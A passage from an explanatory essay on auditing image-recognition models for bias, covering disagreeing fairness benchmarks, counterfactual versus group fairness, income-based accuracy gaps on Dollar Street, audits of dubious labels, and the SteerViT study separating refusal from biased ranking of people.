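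The direction of a gap can depend on the benchmark. Models that detect people did better on darker skin with FHIBE but better on lighter skin with FACET, an older benchmark, so a company could pass one audit and fail the other with the same software. Xiang and colleagues found that results depended on pose and on how much of the body was visible. For one model, the skin-tone difference was no longer statistically significant among pictures that showed most of the body, though the smaller number of pictures may have contributed to that.

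Small groups can show large accuracy gaps by chance. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups in FHIBE, with a median of nine pictures each. If a model were 90% accurate for everyone, it would get all nine of nine independent pictures right about 39% of the time, and six or fewer right about 5% of the time. Across more than a thousand groups, an auditor would see many gaps of 33 points or more where no real difference existed. To avoid this, Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and required stronger evidence the more pairs they compared.

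FHIBE's well-intentioned design also created some weaknesses. Higher pay for people who were hard to recruit gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. The team removed 3,848 suspicious pictures, then searched online by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14, so the pictures of about 3.5% of the remaining people may be suspect. Volunteers also tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera. On many tasks, models did better on FHIBE than on scraped pictures, so error rates measured on it may be lower than those in everyday use.

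### Two fairness tests that can disagree

An accuracy-gap audit compares a model's accuracy across groups, which researchers treat as a question of group fairness. Another approach is to take one person's picture, change only the attribute of interest and check whether the model's answer changes, which tests counterfactual fairness. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies group fairness.

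They used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in two well-known face datasets, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators rejected poor edits, which left 230 edited pictures from CelebA and 144 from LFW. The counterfactual score is the share of pictures for which the edit changes the model's answer:

$$\text{CD} = P\big(\hat{Y}(x') \neq \hat{Y}(x)\big)$$

where *x* is the original picture, *x′* the edited one and *Ŷ* the model's answer. For group fairness, they used a criterion called equalized odds, under which people with the same correct label should get each answer equally often, whatever their group:

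$$\text{DEO} = \max_{y,\,y'} \big| P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y) \big|$$

Here *A* is the group and *Y* the correct label. DEO is stricter than a gap in overall accuracy because it compares people with each correct label separately. A perfectly fair model would score zero on both measures. For classifiers that decide whether a person in CelebA has blond hair, the results included these:

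| Training method | Accuracy | Answers changed by the edit (CD) | Group gap (DEO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| With edited pictures added | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 points |
| With a penalty for changed answers | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points |

The penalty cut the share of changed answers to a quarter, but the group gap did not shrink. On LFW, where the classifier predicts whether a person is smiling, the same method halved the changed answers and slightly widened the group gap.

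Jung and colleagues explain this with the example of hair length. The edits change features such as the jawline and beard, but not hair length. A classifier that takes long hair as a sign of blondness will give the same answer before and after the edit, but it will still treat men and women differently as groups because more women have long hair. The researchers report that models can satisfy both criteria once training reduces their reliance on such features.

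This limits what an auditor can conclude from edited photographs, including those in Xu's test of the LAION aesthetic predictor. Even an edit meant to isolate one attribute also depends on somebody's view of what that attribute consists of. Jung and colleagues' annotators had a list of ten features for sex, including the Adam's apple and cheekbones. The team admits that makeup is not a sex characteristic, but the list included it because the editing program kept removing it.

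### Rich homes, poor homes and the names of things

An auditor can use the same steps to compare accuracy on pictures grouped by region or income level rather than by kind of person, but finding the pictures is difficult. Xiang and colleagues cite an estimate that 82.5% of the pictures in the MS COCO dataset come from North America and Europe and 3% from Africa.

Dollar Street contains 38,479 photographs of household objects and everyday activities from 63 countries. It records each household's monthly income, from about $27 to nearly $20,000, so auditors can compare a model's accuracy across income levels. Its coverage of countries is uneven, with 4,704 pictures from India but only 45 from Canada. If a model classified 90% of the Canadian pictures correctly, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, so comparisons by income are more reliable than comparisons between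 single countries.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used Dollar Street to test how well CLIP finds objects in richer and poorer homes. For each label, CLIP ranked all the pictures by how well they matched it. If 100 pictures had the label "bed", the score was the share of those pictures that appeared in CLIP's top 100. CLIP did better on pictures from richer homes.

Part of the problem was the category names. In Dollar Street, the label "bed" covers the straw mats that people sleep on in some homes, and "refrigerator" covers clay pots and cooler boxes. The team proposed describing objects by their function instead, for example as "an object that provides a place to sleep". They used a language model to write the descriptions. People in seven countries checked some of these and judged 90% of the ones they checked accurate.

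With CLIP, searching by function narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points across 270 labels. With SigLIP 2, a newer model, the gap narrowed by 11 points. But CLIP also found fewer of the right pictures overall when searching by function. For example, a search for an object that cleans dishes returned dishes and cutlery. Combining the name and the function worked better, clearly improving results for poorer homes and slightly worsening them for richer ones.

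A smaller accuracy gap is not always an improvement. If a school's lunch camera recognises rich children's lunches more accurately than poor children's, the school could close the gap by making the camera worse at recognising rich children's lunches. An auditor should publish each group's accuracy beside the gap, so readers can see which group's accuracy changed.

Renaming the objects also changes the list of categories, which most gap audits keep fixed. Nwatu and colleagues searched the category lists of seven datasets for 100 objects that appear rarely in Dollar Street, such as calabashes. ImageNet's contest version had eight of them, and 34 were in none of the seven lists. An auditor can't measure a model's accuracy on an object that has no category, so the most complete failures may never appear as accuracy gaps.

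### Equal accuracy on a dubious category

Suppose a classifier includes ImageNet's old category "washerwoman", and an auditor tests it on women from several ethnic groups. If the classifier matches the annotators' labels 90% of the time in every group, the accuracy gap is zero. But neither a zero gap nor perfect accuracy would answer Luccioni and Crawford's objection that a person hanging up laundry should not get such a label at all.

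The annotators may have been unfair in a way that the audit can't detect. For example, they might have labeled most dark-skinned women with laundry "washerwoman" and most light-skinned women with laundry "homemaker". A classifier that copied this habit equally well for both groups would pass, because the auditor treats the annotators' labels as correct. Comparing how often each group gets the label would reveal the difference, but the auditor would have to think of doing so. Comparing accuracy for women and men would not reveal it, because a washerwoman is female by definition and no picture of a man could correctly have that label.

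Raji and colleagues found a real case of this. Some of the software they audited could also name celebrities, and in a test on 80 famous people, Microsoft's product was 98.7% accurate and Clarifai's 95.0%. The team then examined which celebrities each product could recognize, estimating Microsoft's list from a dataset the company had released. Among the names whose ethnicity they could look up, 37% of Microsoft's and 75% of Clarifai's were white. The accuracy figures could not show that someone had decided who counts as a celebrity.

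A harmless label can also have a large accuracy gap. "Blond hair" insults nobody, and a photograph can usually show whether it applies, so a close reader would probably pass over it. In Jung and colleagues' study, an ordinary classifier got the label right 95.5% of the time, yet had a gap of 47 points between men and women. With so few errors overall, a gap that large must affect a small group, presumably blond men. Reading the label would not reveal the gap, and looking through the pictures would at most suggest that blond men were rare.

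Reading a dataset's labels and counting the people in its pictures can both miss a problem. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* examined ImageNet's "basketball" category, whose label is also plain. A count would have found nothing wrong, since about 55% of the training pictures included a white person and 53% a Black person. But among the pictures whose "basketball" classification was hardest to change, 78% included a Black person and 44% a white person. The paper also tested pairs of similar photographs from the web. The classifier labeled every picture with a Black player "basketball" and gave the matching picture a different label. This test used only a handful of pairs and didn't measure an error rate for either group, so it justifies an accuracy-gap audit but can't replace one.

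The two approaches differ in several ways:

| | Accuracy-gap audit | Audit of values |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the model make more mistakes on some groups? | Which side of an open question do the labels, pictures or answers favour? |
| Taken as given | The categories, the right answers and the groups | That the question is open, and which views count as its sides |
| Evidence | Error rates on labelled test pictures | Labels, pictures, makers' documents, or results on rival test sets |
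| Repeatability | High, with the same pictures and the same version of the model | High for rival test sets, lower for interpretation |
| Typical remedy | More varied training data or a retrained model | A changed list of categories, or an open decision about which view to take |
| Typical mistake | Treating a small gap as proof that a system is fit to use | Treating a few striking examples, or a recognition error, as a position |

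An audit of values can use the same arithmetic as an accuracy-gap audit, since comparing a model's accuracy on rival test sets also produces a gap. But images of hens in farmyards and hens in cages represent two views of farming, while images of faces with lighter and darker skin represent people who are entitled to the same service.

### Refusing a request and ranking people

Having a model refuse to apply a dubious category can leave the underlying bias in place, as Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*. They audited SteerViT, a model that takes a picture and a phrase and produces a heat map of where the phrase applies.

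The team arranged images of four people in a grid and gave the model phrases that didn't single anyone out. In one test, the four were computer-generated women who differed only in apparent race. Given the phrase "the man", the model pointed most strongly at the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% for an even-handed model. In other grids, the model picked the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for words describing criminals than for words describing occupations.

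An ordinary accuracy-gap audit would miss this, because the model classified gender correctly for 94% to 99% of people in every racial group when given one picture at a time. It could classify each of the four as a woman and still rank one of them as the most like a man.

SteerViT also cannot refuse a request. Its heat map always sums to one, like an ImageNet classifier's probabilities, so it highlights part of the image even when asked for "the criminal" or for a pizza that isn't there. The researchers retrained it in three ways and measured refusal with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher refusal score to a request it should refuse than to one it should answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

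| Version | Refusal (AUROC) | "The man" picks the Black woman | Extra picks of the Black person for crime words |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.52 | 75.6% | 9.2 points |
| Trained only to refuse | 0.99 | 69.9% | 10.1 points |
| Trained only to treat people evenly | No refusal output | 30.2% | −0.2 points |
| Trained for both | 0.997 | 29.4% | 1.4 points |

The version trained only to refuse would pass almost any test of refusals, but its ranking of people had hardly changed. That ranking matters whenever a request is not refused, and even the version trained for both refused only 62% of the sensitive words that were not used in its training.

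These results come from the most biased of seven released versions of SteerViT. Four other models that find things in pictures from a phrase showed no link between crime words and Black people. The effects were also smaller in real photographs, where crime words raised the share of picks by 2.6 points. Retraining reduced that increase only to 1.8 points.

Azizi and colleagues also chose what the retrained model should refuse. They trained it to refuse the phrase "the Muslim" but answer "the Black person", on the grounds that perceived race is visible and religion is not, and they acknowledge that the training labels set this policy. Anyone who doubts that race can be read from a photograph would choose a different rule. The model's refusal score of 0.997 shows only that it follows the rule it was trained on.

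### Arguments for and against measuring gaps

The main objection to gap audits is that they can make a harmful task look respectable. Raji and colleagues argue that gender classification does harm even when it is correct, because it can promote stereotypes and excludes people who are neither male nor female. On this view, the companies that improved after Gender Shades perhaps should not sell gender classification. The choice of groups can also leave people out. In one case, faulty facial analysis locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, and an audit with two genders and two skin types has no group for them.

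Critics also worry that if face recognition works equally well on everybody, a government can track everybody equally well. Trying to close an accuracy gap may itself be harmful, because companies need more pictures of the people their software fails on. After Gender Shades, IBM built a face recognition dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in one. Raji and colleagues also mention a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect the faces of millions of citizens, partly from street cameras.

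These are strong reasons not to treat a small gap as approval, but weaker reasons not to measure the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that police face recognition networks in the United States already covered at least 117 million people, and that African Americans were more likely to be the subject of a search. As long as the police use such software, innocent people are better off if it doesn't confuse them with suspects. Opponents of the technology can also cite the measured gaps. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling such software to the police, at least for a time. Nationwide protests against racism were the immediate cause, so it is hard to judge how much the audit contributed.

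The best argument for gap audits is that people can check the numbers and settle disagreements about them. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its update, while the repeat test found 17%. The figures differed because IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. By contrast, the two sides in the JAFFE dispute still don't agree on which assumptions are built into the dataset. A regulator can also set a numerical limit and test for it every year. Some American bills and their supporting memos proposed using audits like Gender Shades to decide whether face software could go on the market.

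Some findings about values are just as easy to enforce, though. For example, anyone can check whether "washerwoman" is still on a list of labels. Publishing accuracy gaps can also lead companies to make their products harder to test. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall.

Raji and colleagues propose that a large accuracy gap can justify delaying or stopping a product, but that a small one can't justify releasing it. Microsoft's 21-point gap in 2017 was a good reason for a police force not to buy its gender classifier. A year later the gap was 1.5 points, which removed that reason, but the force would still have had to explain why it needed software to classify people by gender.
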